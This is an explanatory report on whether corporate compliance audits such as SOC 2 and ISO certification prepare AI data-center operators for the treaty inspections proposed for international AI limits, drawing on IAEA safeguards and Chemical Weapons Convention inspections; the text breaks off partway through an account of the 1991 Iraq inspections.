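# Company compliance audits and treaty inspections for undeclared activity: does one prepare firms for the other?

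## Two ways of checking a company, and why they are compared

In a compliance audit, an outside auditor, usually hired by the company, checks whether the company meets stated standards within an agreed scope. The scope sets which systems, sites, dates and criteria the audit covers. In a treaty inspection, foreign or international officials check whether a state is keeping an agreement. Companies that run cloud data centers or build AI models go through compliance audits constantly. None has gone through a treaty inspection of its AI work, because no treaty provides for one. Several proposals for international limits on AI development would introduce such inspections, and some of their supporters are optimistic because companies already undergo other checks.

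### One data center, two visitors

A hypothetical company owns a data center with four halls of AI chips and rents most of the capacity to AI developers. It hires an accounting firm to produce a SOC 2 report, an opinion on a service company's description of its system and on the controls protecting it. The company also writes a management assertion, its own claim about the system and the controls, and the firm sends an auditor to test that claim. To check whether the controls are working, she picks names from the list of people who can enter the halls and looks for the approval behind each one. The agreed scope covers only three halls, so she does not enter the fourth. This does not weaken her report as long as it describes the scope honestly.

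In September an inspector arrives under an imaginary AI treaty. The government has told the treaty body that this site has three halls holding 30,000 chips, and has listed the training work done on them. The inspector counts the chips and reads the same door records that the auditor read. He is also looking for anything the government left out, so he asks why the building draws more power than three halls need and what is behind the door at the end of the corridor.

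The same employees might escort both the auditor and the inspector, and both would use much of the same paperwork. But the inspector most wants to see the fourth hall, which the auditor had no reason to enter.

### Correctness and completeness

The vocabulary for this difference comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and calls this work safeguards. A declaration is a state's formal list of the sites, materials or activities that a treaty requires it to report. Activity is undeclared if the treaty bans it or requires the state to report it, and the declaration leaves it out. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA counts nuclear activities as undeclared only if the state was obliged to declare them.

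An AI treaty would therefore have to settle what belongs on the list. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) outlines one version, which would itemize a data center's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The developer or the data center operator would file this inventory confidentially with a central authority. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no such authority exists.

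A declaration is correct if what it reports is true, and complete if it reports everything it should. According to IAEA training slides, checking correctness supports the conclusion that nobody has diverted declared material, while checking completeness supports the conclusion that the state has no undeclared material. A compliance audit mostly tests correctness, and it tests completeness only inside the boundary that the company and the auditor have agreed on.

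The IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which dates from 1971, covers all their peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but for about twenty years the agency concentrated on material at declared facilities. Then undeclared material and activities were found at undeclared places in some of these states. In an IAEA timeline (2014), the shift toward checking for undeclared material begins with Iraq in 1991. In 1993 the agency's Board of Governors called it essential to verify that North Korea's first report was both correct and complete. In March 1995 the Board applied the same two tests to every state with a comprehensive agreement (IAEA 2013), and in 1997 it approved a model protocol giving inspectors wider access to information and places. Two decades of routine visits to declared sites had not by themselves given the agency a way to find hidden ones, which is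 a reason for caution about how much a company learns from routine audits.

The IAEA still sometimes reaches one finding without the other. In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the additional protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

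Completeness is harder to establish because it is a negative claim, that nothing has been left out. No number of clean visits can prove it, since one hidden hall would disprove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists this lopsided burden of proof among the main challenges of checking an AI agreement. The IAEA therefore offers "credible" assurance and says it does not offer absolute assurance.

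Some treaty inspections do not attempt completeness. The five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have what the glossary calls voluntary offer agreements. The state lists eligible facilities, and the IAEA selects some of them and tries to detect any improper withdrawal of material from those it selected. This is close to an agreed audit scope. The United States and China, whose consent an AI treaty would most need, have therefore not accepted the imaginary inspector's kind of search for their own nuclear programs.

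### Where a violation can sit

For states with comprehensive agreements the IAEA pursues three detection objectives, and each corresponds to a different hiding place.

A violation can involve a false figure in a declaration. For example, the declaration might list 30,000 chips when the halls contain only 27,000 and the other 3,000 are in use elsewhere. The nuclear equivalent is the diversion of declared material from a declared facility. An auditor's habits are useful here because the task is to compare a record with what it describes.

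It can also be in an unlisted room of a declared site, such as the fourth hall. Here the IAEA aims to detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and the violator may not need a separate room. In the glossary's example, an operator slips undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to make plutonium, and takes them out again. The counterpart in a data center would be a banned training run on declared chips, fitted in among permitted jobs, and an inspector who counted the chips would find them all in place.

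The violation can also be at an unlisted site, such as a warehouse in another province that appears in no declaration or audit scope. Here the IAEA looks for undeclared material or activities "in the State as a whole". A visit to the first data center will not reveal the warehouse, however well it goes, so inspectors need a lead from somewhere else. The lead might come from a government's national technical means, such as satellites, which let it watch another state without that state's help. It might also come from compute accounting, which tracks AI chips and their use so that missing chips or unreported work can be noticed. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power at the visible projects, with satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution.

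### Who is under suspicion

A compliance audit checks the company's own claims. But a treaty binds states, and the IAEA defines non-compliance as a violation by a state. If the inspector finds chips in the fourth hall, the government of the country being inspected, called the host state, has to answer for them, no matter who put them there.

Who put them there is a separate question. *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System*, an IAEA training paper (Buechler, 1983), lists facility operators, individuals, groups and states as potential diverters. At a commercial data center, the customer is another possible culprit, and the imaginary site shows how much the cases differ.

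Suppose the company has hidden the hall from its own government to get ahead of competitors. The government has been deceived too, so it has every reason to help the inspector. If the government has instead ordered the company to keep the hall secret, even an excellent audit record and truthful managers will not help, because the law may forbid those managers to speak. In the last case, the company and the government are both honest, and nobody at the site knows that a customer has rented chips in small lots under several names to carry out a banned training run.

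The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, notes that developers can get around some hardware checks by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. The brief also describes a reporting system in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the computing provider would confirm the notification before granting access. The provider would therefore do some of the checking itself.

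Compliance audits largely serve customers, who want to know that their data is safe with the company. Auditors look favorably on controls that stop employees from seeing what customers run, but those controls can leave the company unable to tell an inspector what a customer ran.

### Why the question is live in 2026

Proposals for a binding agreement were circulating before this year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

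In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organization that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Its rival Anthropic had made a similar statement a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. SiliconANGLE (2026) described enforcement as the open question, because developers train their models inside data centers where outsiders can see little.

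On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that society may need the option to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means of pacing the whole field do not yet exist. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

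A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By August 2 there were 1,324 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An early tally that Mowshowitz quotes counted 546 signatories at Anthropic, about a tenth of its staff, and 350 at OpenAI, about 3 percent.

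Both companies endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on developing them. These are vague commitments to help build the tools. The statement does not call for a slowdown now, and neither it nor the two endorsements mention inspectors. Fortune (2026) described the statement's language as careful and slightly vague.

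Governments have gone less far, and there is no AI treaty with inspections. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers published the same month, finds that some of the available checking methods are more mature than others, and that workable arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with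 officials and industry.

### Two questions and three views

Whether audits prepare companies for treaty inspection involves two questions. The first is whether a company with years of audits behind it would cope better with an inspection than a company without them. It might have better records, staff used to outsiders, and a quicker way of producing evidence. The second is whether advocates of a treaty can infer from companies' tolerance of audits that they would accept inspectors too. A company could be well prepared for an inspection and still refuse it, or be willing but disorganized on the day. The company's consent would not settle the matter anyway, because the host state is the party to the treaty.

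Writers on AI verification do not always distinguish the two. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the "longstanding practice of private sector verifiers" strengthens the case for checks based on computing power. Its examples are airlines that check passenger lists, banks that check identities, and computing providers that must supply information to help keep child abuse material offline. In the first two, companies check their customers, which supports the idea that a cloud provider could do the same but offers little evidence that it would let a foreign official into its own data halls. Choussat and Khoja use "auditors" and "inspectors" for the same people, and rely on the monitoring that AI companies already run to make inspection easy. They treat the search for hidden projects as a separate job, for which the comparison with audits offers less support.

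One view is that audit experience prepares companies for treaty inspections, because inspections draw on the same records, escorts and habits of answering outsiders. A second is that today's audits are too weak for a treaty, but governments and companies can gradually make them strong enough by using more independent auditors and widening the scope of audits. A third is that the comparison is misleading, because auditors test what a company has chosen to claim while inspectors search for what a state has left out, so long experience with audits may give companies false confidence about inspections.

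## How a compliance audit works, from scope to report

The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that large customers expect at least a SOC 2 report from a company that sells cloud software. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. It calls this kind of work an examination, in which the auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on a claim the company has made. When the auditor arrives at the imaginary company with four halls from the earlier example, the company has already made most of the decisions about what she will look at.

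### What the company decides first

Management decides the outline of the examination before it hires an auditor. KPMG's guide *SOC2* (2025) lists the choices: the services and system to cover, the categories of criteria, the type of report, the dates, and whether to include suppliers.

The company also picks the auditor. The accounting firm must be independent of its client, but the client pays it and can hire a different firm the next year. Companies facing their first audit often begin with a readiness assessment, a rehearsal that finds gaps while there is still time to fix them. Rehearsal helps because the company knows in advance roughly what the auditor will ask. Some well-prepared companies complete an examination in as little as twelve weeks, though KPMG finds that companies often underestimate the work.

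Next, the imaginary company draws the boundary of its examination around three halls. A SOC 2 examination covers a system that delivers a service, which need not include everything the company owns. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a table on the US Labor Department's website, contrasts this with a related cybersecurity examination that normally covers the whole organization. Zeltser points out that companies have an incentive to leave out their weakest processes, and advises customers to ask what a report excludes. The auditor can object if the description of the system misleads readers, since her opinion covers that description, but she cannot add a fourth hall to the service the company asked her to examine.

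The AICPA has more say over the criteria, which it publishes in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company selects the categories, and the criteria in each form what Schellman, an audit firm, calls a "preset baseline". The company designs its own controls to meet those criteria. For instance, one security criterion calls for limiting physical access to authorized people, and the imaginary company's control is a rule that a manager must approve every door permission.

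Companies used to have more freedom over what an audit covered. SAS 70, a 1992 standard for controls that could affect customers' financial statements, set no fixed criteria and let the provider choose which controls to present. Customers still came to treat SAS 70 reports as proof of security, and in 2010, as Zeltser recounts, the AICPA began replacing the standard with a family of reports that includes SOC 2. The profession can therefore tighten an audit when its users need more from it. But none of SOC 2's five categories concerns what customers use their computing for, so a banned training run could meet the criteria for security, availability and confidentiality, and the auditor would have no criterion for whether the run was allowed.

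The company also chooses between two types of report. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and on whether the controls are well designed as of a single date. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, and it describes the auditor's tests and their results. The type 2 report is much stronger evidence, because a control can be well designed and still not work in practice. However, management picks the period, and Zeltser warns that a company can time it to avoid months it knows were bad.

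There can also be a gap between one report and the next. Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports*, a guide for customers, calls the time since the last report the bridge period. Customers can ask for a bridge letter, in which the company itself says whether its controls have materially changed during that time, but no auditor gives an opinion on the letter.

### Leaving a supplier out

If a landlord owns the building and employs the guards at the gate, the company's controls depend partly on the landlord's. Management also chooses between two ways of handling this. Under the inclusive method, the system description covers the landlord's relevant controls, and the auditor examines them. Under the carve-out method, the description identifies the landlord's services, but the auditor does not examine the landlord's controls.

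A carve-out is legitimate and often sensible, since a small software company could hardly get an auditor into its cloud provider's data centers. Deloitte lists cloud services and data center hosting as typical examples, and tells customers to obtain the supplier's own report. An AI developer's customer might need one report on the developer, another on the cloud company and a third on the data center's landlord. Each report would have its own scope and dates, and probably its own auditor, so no single auditor would have examined the whole arrangement.

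The related cybersecurity examination does not allow this. In that examination, management is responsible for every control in its security program, including those that a third party operates.

### The assertion and the evidence

The auditor starts from the management assertion rather than from an open question such as "what happens in this building?" In a type 2 examination, management states in writing that its description presents the system as it was during the period, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively. The auditor's opinion covers the same three points.

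Management decides whether to sign. If it refuses, the auditor should withdraw where practicable, under draft AICPA rules. The US Government Accountability Office discussed these rules in a letter to the AICPA and objected only to details of the wording (GAO 2026). The auditor may also have to turn the work down at the start. In its answers on the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), the accounting firm RSM asked for the new rules to state that an auditor who expects to be unable to get the evidence may not accept the job, unless a law requires the examination. Withdrawal protects the auditor's reputation and leaves the company without a report, but it doesn't give anyone access to a room the company wanted to keep closed.

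Once the work begins, the auditor decides what evidence she needs, and the company's staff find it for her. *AT Section 9101*, an interpretation from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, lists the usual methods for examining a defense contractor's ethics program: reading policies, questioning staff, inspecting records, confirming claims with employees or others, and watching people at work. A SOC 2 auditor uses similar methods. For the door rule, she works from the company's list of people allowed into the halls.

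The auditor chooses sample sizes and tests and should fit them to the client, but some audit firms have not been doing so. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes firms, some of them heavily reliant on outside software platforms, whose SOC 2 engagements had identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The AICPA now tells the accountants who review other firms' work to look for this. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare several engagements, often about five, because the repetition is hard to see in a single file.

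### What a sample can miss

Suppose the list is long and 5% of the permissions on it lack an approval. A name picked at random then has a 0.95 chance of being in order. If the auditor picks 25 names at random, the chance that all of them are in order is 0.95 to the 25th power, or about 0.28, so she would miss the problem entirely more than a quarter of the time. With 60 names, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%.

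If a share *p* of the items is faulty and the auditor draws *n* of them at random, the chance of finding no fault is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The formula assumes a long list, and on a short one the chance of missing every fault is slightly lower. It also assumes that the auditor recognizes any fault in the sample, but a forged approval might deceive her.

| Faulty share of the list | Chance that a sample of 25 finds none | Chance that a sample of 60 finds none |
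|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| Faulty items exist, but none is on the list | 100% | 100% |

With samples of this size, an auditor is likely to detect a rule that fails often but miss a rare breach. Customers can usually accept this, because a door rule that works 999 times in 1,000 is a good rule. Under a treaty, however, the one failure might be the whole violation.

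The last row of the table is a different problem, which a larger sample does not solve. If forty people enter the fourth hall with metal keys and the door system has never recorded them, the auditor could check every name on the list, find an approval for each, and still not find those forty people. The 28% and the 5% apply only to the names the company put on the list.

Auditors' standard answer to this problem is to test in the opposite direction. The auditor stands in the second hall, notes who comes in, and looks for those people on the list, rather than picking a name from the list and looking for the approval. She can also watch an employee produce the list from the door system, to see that nobody has filtered it. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), changes the AICPA proposed that year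 would require examiners to obtain evidence that the information they rely on is accurate and complete. The auditor's two checks do test completeness, and an inspector would use similar ones. But the auditor can run them only inside the boundary, so she misses the people with metal keys, who never pass through the second hall.

### Exceptions, replies and the opinion

If the auditor finds no approval for two of the 25 permissions, she records an exception, meaning a case in which the control did not work as described. Management can reply, perhaps that a manager approved both by telephone and that the company has since changed its procedure. Such replies may appear in a section of the report that the auditor has not audited, and Deloitte advises customers to check whether the auditor tested the fix.

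The auditor alone decides on the opinion. She can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that names the points on which the company fell short, or an adverse one, or she can decline to give any because she could not get enough evidence. An exception does not rule out a clean opinion. If guards also check every visitor against the approvals, she may still judge that the company met the criterion. For this reason, Deloitte tells customers to read the detailed test results as well as the opinion.

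The report also lists controls that customers must run, such as removing former employees from the customer's accounts. The auditor does not test these, though the company's controls may be inadequate without them.

The company and the auditor restrict a SOC 2 report to readers who know enough about the system to understand it, including customers, prospective customers, business partners and informed regulators. A SOC 3 report is a shorter, public summary. A SOC 2 report gives one audit firm's opinion about one system and period, so readers have to judge whether that system is the one that matters. The AICPA stresses that the report is not a certification, according to a Journal of Accountancy podcast page.

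### ISO certificates

Certification is the other common model. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organization manages information security, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks, and how it corrects failures. The company defines the scope, as in SOC 2, and hires a certification body. It also states in writing which controls from the standard's reference list apply and justifies leaving out the rest. Auditors review the documents, then test the system in practice. If the certification body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with smaller surveillance audits during that time.

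ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An organization must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them and keep its procedures under review. The standard does not limit how much computing a training run may use or require anyone to report training runs to a government.

A company can show an ISO certificate to anybody, but it shares a SOC 2 report only with selected readers. The certificate lists little more than the company's name, the standard, the dates and a short statement of scope. A SOC 2 Type 2 report includes the auditor's tests and the exceptions, so it would be far more useful to a treaty inspector preparing for a visit.

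### The largest cloud companies, and who may visit

Amazon, Microsoft and Google go through all of these. Each has SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for its cloud business, and ISO 42001 certification for at least some AI services. Their staff therefore deal with outside auditors throughout the year.

Customers have a harder time getting into data centers. Amazon has told them in its compliance guidance that it does not offer tours, because each building serves many customers and one customer's visitors would be a risk to the others. It has referred them to the auditor's report instead. Deloitte notes that a customer without a right-to-audit clause in its contract may be unable to do further checks on site. One audit shared by thousands of customers is cheaper and safer than thousands of visits, but the customers then depend on the scope and tests of an audit they did not commission.

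Financial regulators have gone further. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms that buy cloud services for critical or important functions to secure the same rights of access, inspection and audit for themselves and their supervisors. The parties can agree on other forms of assurance where a visit would affect the rights of other customers. In November 2025 European authorities named the cloud businesses of all three companies among the critical suppliers they would oversee directly.

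Large cloud companies already accept, at least in law, that officials may inspect their premises. This is better evidence about treaty inspection than SOC 2 reports are, because the company does not choose the officials. However, the officials check whether a bank could survive an outage or a security breach, not whether another customer is secretly training a model.

### How certain an auditor has to be

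*AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a chapter in a handbook for accountants, defines the auditor's aim in an examination as reasonable assurance that the subject matter is free from material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence short of certainty, and the standards do not set a percentage for it. Auditors aim for the same level when they audit a company's financial statements, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

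The IAEA's "credible" assurance also stops short of certainty, but a SOC 2 auditor's assurance covers only the three halls in the description.

Part of the auditor's evidence is management's word. In an examination that starts from an assertion, such as a SOC 2 examination, she must request both the assertion and written representations from management, as Weaver's *AICPA Issues Clarified Attestation Standard* explains. In the representations, managers typically confirm that they have handed over the relevant records and disclosed the problems they know about. The auditor cannot base her opinion on these representations alone, but for some claims, such as "there is nothing else you should know", she may have little other evidence. False representations make it easier to blame the managers afterwards, but they don't help the auditor detect the lie.

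### What auditors must do about fraud

According to CPA Academy, which trains accountants, one of an auditor's duties in an examination is to report known or suspected fraud, or breaches of law, to the responsible party. In a SOC 2 examination, the responsible party is the company's management. This works well if a junior employee has been selling door passes, but not if management itself ordered the concealment, because the auditor would then be reporting it to the people who ordered it.

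The 2026 proposals would require more thorough work on fraud and suspected breaches of law. Such changes can affect SOC 2 work even though the AICPA did not draft them specifically for SOC 2, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. If the AICPA adopts the proposals, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). The draft ties fraud to a misstatement in the subject matter or the assertion. A company that openly limits its description to three halls has made no misstatement about the fourth, so the tougher rules would still give the auditor no reason to visit it.

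Financial-statement auditors have a stronger duty, and their work shows that an auditor need not take the client's word. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards apply in more than 130 jurisdictions, published a revised fraud standard, ISA 240, in July 2025. During the consultation, some respondents wanted the standard to say that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud, but the board refused. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) states that detecting material misstatements due to fraud is an inherent part of the auditor's job, although a properly conducted audit may still miss some.

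The new standard takes effect for financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. According to IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), it requires auditors to design their tests without favoring evidence that supports management, make some procedures unpredictable, and find out how the company's whistleblower program works. Before finishing, they must check whether their view of the fraud risks still holds.

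The board also deleted two reassuring phrases. The first mentioned the auditor's past experience of management's honesty, and IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that auditors should come to each audit with "a fresh pair of eyes". The second allowed auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms generally objected to the second deletion, fearing it would widen their responsibilities. Regulators generally thought the board had not gone far enough, because the same idea survives in another of its standards. Auditors still need not design tests specifically to find forgeries, but they must investigate if something makes them doubt a document.

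Financial auditors also look for omissions. A company that wants to appear healthier than it is may leave debts out of its accounts, so auditors examine payments made after the year ends and trace them to bills the company should have recorded earlier. The method works because banks and suppliers keep records the company does not control. Choussat and Khoja's proposal to check chip makers' sales records relies on the same idea.

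In practice, auditors often fall short of the rules. In 2022 the chief accountant's office of the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported that inspections of audit firms consistently found auditors who were not skeptical enough and did not respond adequately to signs of fraud. Some had only asked questions when they should have tested the underlying details (SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*).

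Forensic audits go further. A forensic accountant usually starts from a suspicion, such as missing money, and follows it through emails, bank records and interviews to find out what happened and who was involved. The IAASB did not want to blur the line between this work and ordinary audits, so it declined to ask auditors for a "suspicious mindset", or even to use words such as "challenge" and "question" in the requirements. It also noted that investigators, not auditors, have the power to seize documents or interrogate people. A forensic accountant hired by a company does not have that power either, and depends on the access that the client, a regulator or a court provides.

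## How treaty inspectors check declared sites and look for undeclared ones

Treaty inspectors have access because the treaty obliges the host state to admit them, and treaties differ greatly in how much access they require. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants, so these visits are probably the closest existing model for a treaty inspection of a cloud company.

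### A routine visit to a chemical plant

The CWC bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, chooses among the declared plants and inspects them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts the inspectors at most private sites. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* gives these categories and limits:

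| Category | What it covers | Declared US site is open to inspection above | Longest routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals developed or used as weapons | 100 grams a year | Set in an agreement for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | Close precursors of weapons, with limited commercial use | 10 tonnes a year for most, less for three chemicals | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and precursors that industry makes in bulk | 200 tonnes a year | 24 hours |
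| Other organic chemicals | Plants that could switch to making toxic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 24 hours |

Suppose a company in Ohio makes thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used in some inks and dyes and as a precursor of mustard gas. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before an inspection. The State Department passes the notice on in writing, and BIS asks whether the company consents. If the company refuses, BIS seeks an administrative warrant.

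A US government Host Team escorts the inspectors. If the company asks, the team comes early to help prepare the briefing, the records and the areas the inspectors will see. This resembles the readiness assessment before a first SOC 2 audit, except that the government does the coaching.

The inspection opens with a company briefing of up to three hours, which does not count toward the 96-hour limit. The company can use the briefing to propose ways for the inspectors to verify its declaration. The inspectors then drive around the site on a "windshield tour", inspect tanks, process lines and waste areas, and review the records. BIS suggests ISO papers as one way to confirm a site's name and owner, so firms can reuse some of their audit paperwork.

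BIS also helps the company protect its secrets. The company and the Host Team plan the tour route to avoid sensitive areas. They can cover equipment, log off computers, limit how many inspectors enter a room, or leave a sensitive item in place without drawing attention to it. When the inspectors ask for more access, the Host Team leader decides whether the request is reasonable and within the scope of the inspection.

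Despite this cooperative manner, the inspectors must also confirm that the plant has no undeclared scheduled chemicals and, in particular, that it is not making any Schedule 1 chemicals. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists possible signs of such production, including armed guards, guard dogs, blast protection, decontamination equipment and emergency shelters. It advises companies to point out which of these a plant lacks and explain any it has, since many American plants have some of them for ordinary reasons. A company can also offer a list of every chemical on the site, including those in its laboratory. A SOC 2 auditor does not have to confirm in a comparable way that something forbidden is absent.

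The inspection is still limited to the declared plant site. US rules define the site by who controls operations, and it includes undeclared plants under the same operator. The fourth hall of the imaginary data center would therefore be on the tour if the company ran it, but could fall outside the site if another firm did, even though one fence surrounds all the halls. The company has to justify the site boundary with official documents.

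### The material balance

At a Schedule 2 site, the inspectors ask for a material balance covering the three previous years and the current year so far. For production, BIS gives this equation:

opening stock + amount produced = transfers + closing stock

Say the Ohio plant started the year with 40 tonnes, made 300 and shipped 310. It should have 30 tonnes left, but the inspectors find 24. The company has to explain the missing 6 tonnes. It might show that 4 went to waste and 2 stayed behind as residue in drums and tank wagons. BIS treats both as normal reasons for a gap. The inspectors can then pick individual batch records and check whether they support the yearly totals.

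Now suppose that the plant also made 20 tonnes on night shifts and shipped them without recording either step. True production and true transfers are each 20 tonnes higher than recorded, so the equation still balances and the tanks hold the amount inspectors expect from the books. A material balance exposes a false figure that leaves a gap, but it cannot expose a run whose production and shipment were both left out of the books.

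To notice the night shifts, the inspectors would need other evidence, such as deliveries of raw material or the plant's utility bills. BIS says inspectors may spot-check utility reports at Schedule 3 sites, where they do not need a full balance. An AI inspector uses the same kind of evidence when asking why a building draws more power than three halls need.

The OPCW team drafts preliminary findings instead of giving a pass or fail grade. The Host Team checks the findings for errors with the company's help, and the leaders of both teams sign them. The final report goes to the US government about two weeks after the inspectors return, and BIS gives the company a copy.

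### Challenge inspections

The CWC has a separate procedure for suspected violations, called a challenge inspection. Any member state may ask the OPCW to inspect any place, declared or not, on another member's territory or under that member's control. A challenge inspection could therefore cover the imaginary warehouse in another province, which a routine inspection could not.

For a challenge inspection, the OPCW gives the US government at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, according to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. The company has four hours to consent after BIS notifies it. If it does not, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the inspection and host teams agree to extend it, and the company must provide samples on request. These rules cover companies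 that have never had to file a declaration, so their staff may never have dealt with an inspector.

The accused state cannot veto the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

The host state can still limit what the team sees, under rules called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, restrict what the laboratory tests for, or let the inspectors enter only a sample of rooms that they choose. But it must then make every reasonable effort to answer their concern by other means. If the imaginary company would not let inspectors read a customer's files in the fourth hall, the government would have to offer something else, perhaps power records or a count of the chips. A company that leaves the hall out of the scope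 of its SOC 2 audit does not have to offer the auditor a substitute.

The two sides also negotiate over the perimeter. The accusing state draws a line around the suspected place. If the place is undeclared, the host state can propose a different line within 24 hours of the team's arrival in the country. If the two sides have not agreed within 72 hours of the team's reaching the host's line, the host's line becomes final. The host must still give some access inside the accusing state's line within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

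Together with the 12 hours' notice, this can give a violator five days to clean up. To make that harder, the convention requires the host to start recording, within 12 hours of the team's arrival, every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors can check departing trucks once they reach the site. These precautions suit chemical plants, where equipment is bulky and residues linger. A data center operator could erase the records of a training run in minutes without removing anything from the site.

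### Why nobody asks for one

In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, although the United States and other members publicly accused fellow members of violations. One explanation is that states do not request such inspections when a great power backs the violator. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give this explanation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

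An accuser also takes risks. It has to give reasons for its request, and good evidence may reveal how its satellites or spies obtained it. If the team finds nothing, the accused state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it, even if it used the five days to hide evidence. It can also request an inspection of the accuser. Members can ask for clarification first, which is less confrontational. A US company that receives such a question from BIS has five working days to answer.

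The IAEA's strongest power is to demand a "special inspection" of a state. Kelley (2023), who took part in weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in practice forfeited this right by leaving it unused for about 50 years. Kelley counts only two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Such a demand affects a state's sovereignty and could cause a major crisis. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary.

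Fear of a challenge inspection may still deter some violators, but nobody can measure that. An AI treaty could have a sound procedure for finding undeclared data centers, but governments might never use it if it relied on one of them accusing another.

### What inspectors missed at Tuwaitha

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site, as Thorne recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Newspapers speculated about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

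In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the country to declare everything it had that could contribute to a nuclear weapon. Iraq first denied having any weapons-usable material, then nine days later admitted that it had some. The first inspection team arrived in May and split into two groups. The group checking the known nuclear fuel soon located most of it. Iraqi staff readily led the inspectors to pits in farmland where the Iraqis had buried part of the fuel during the bombing.

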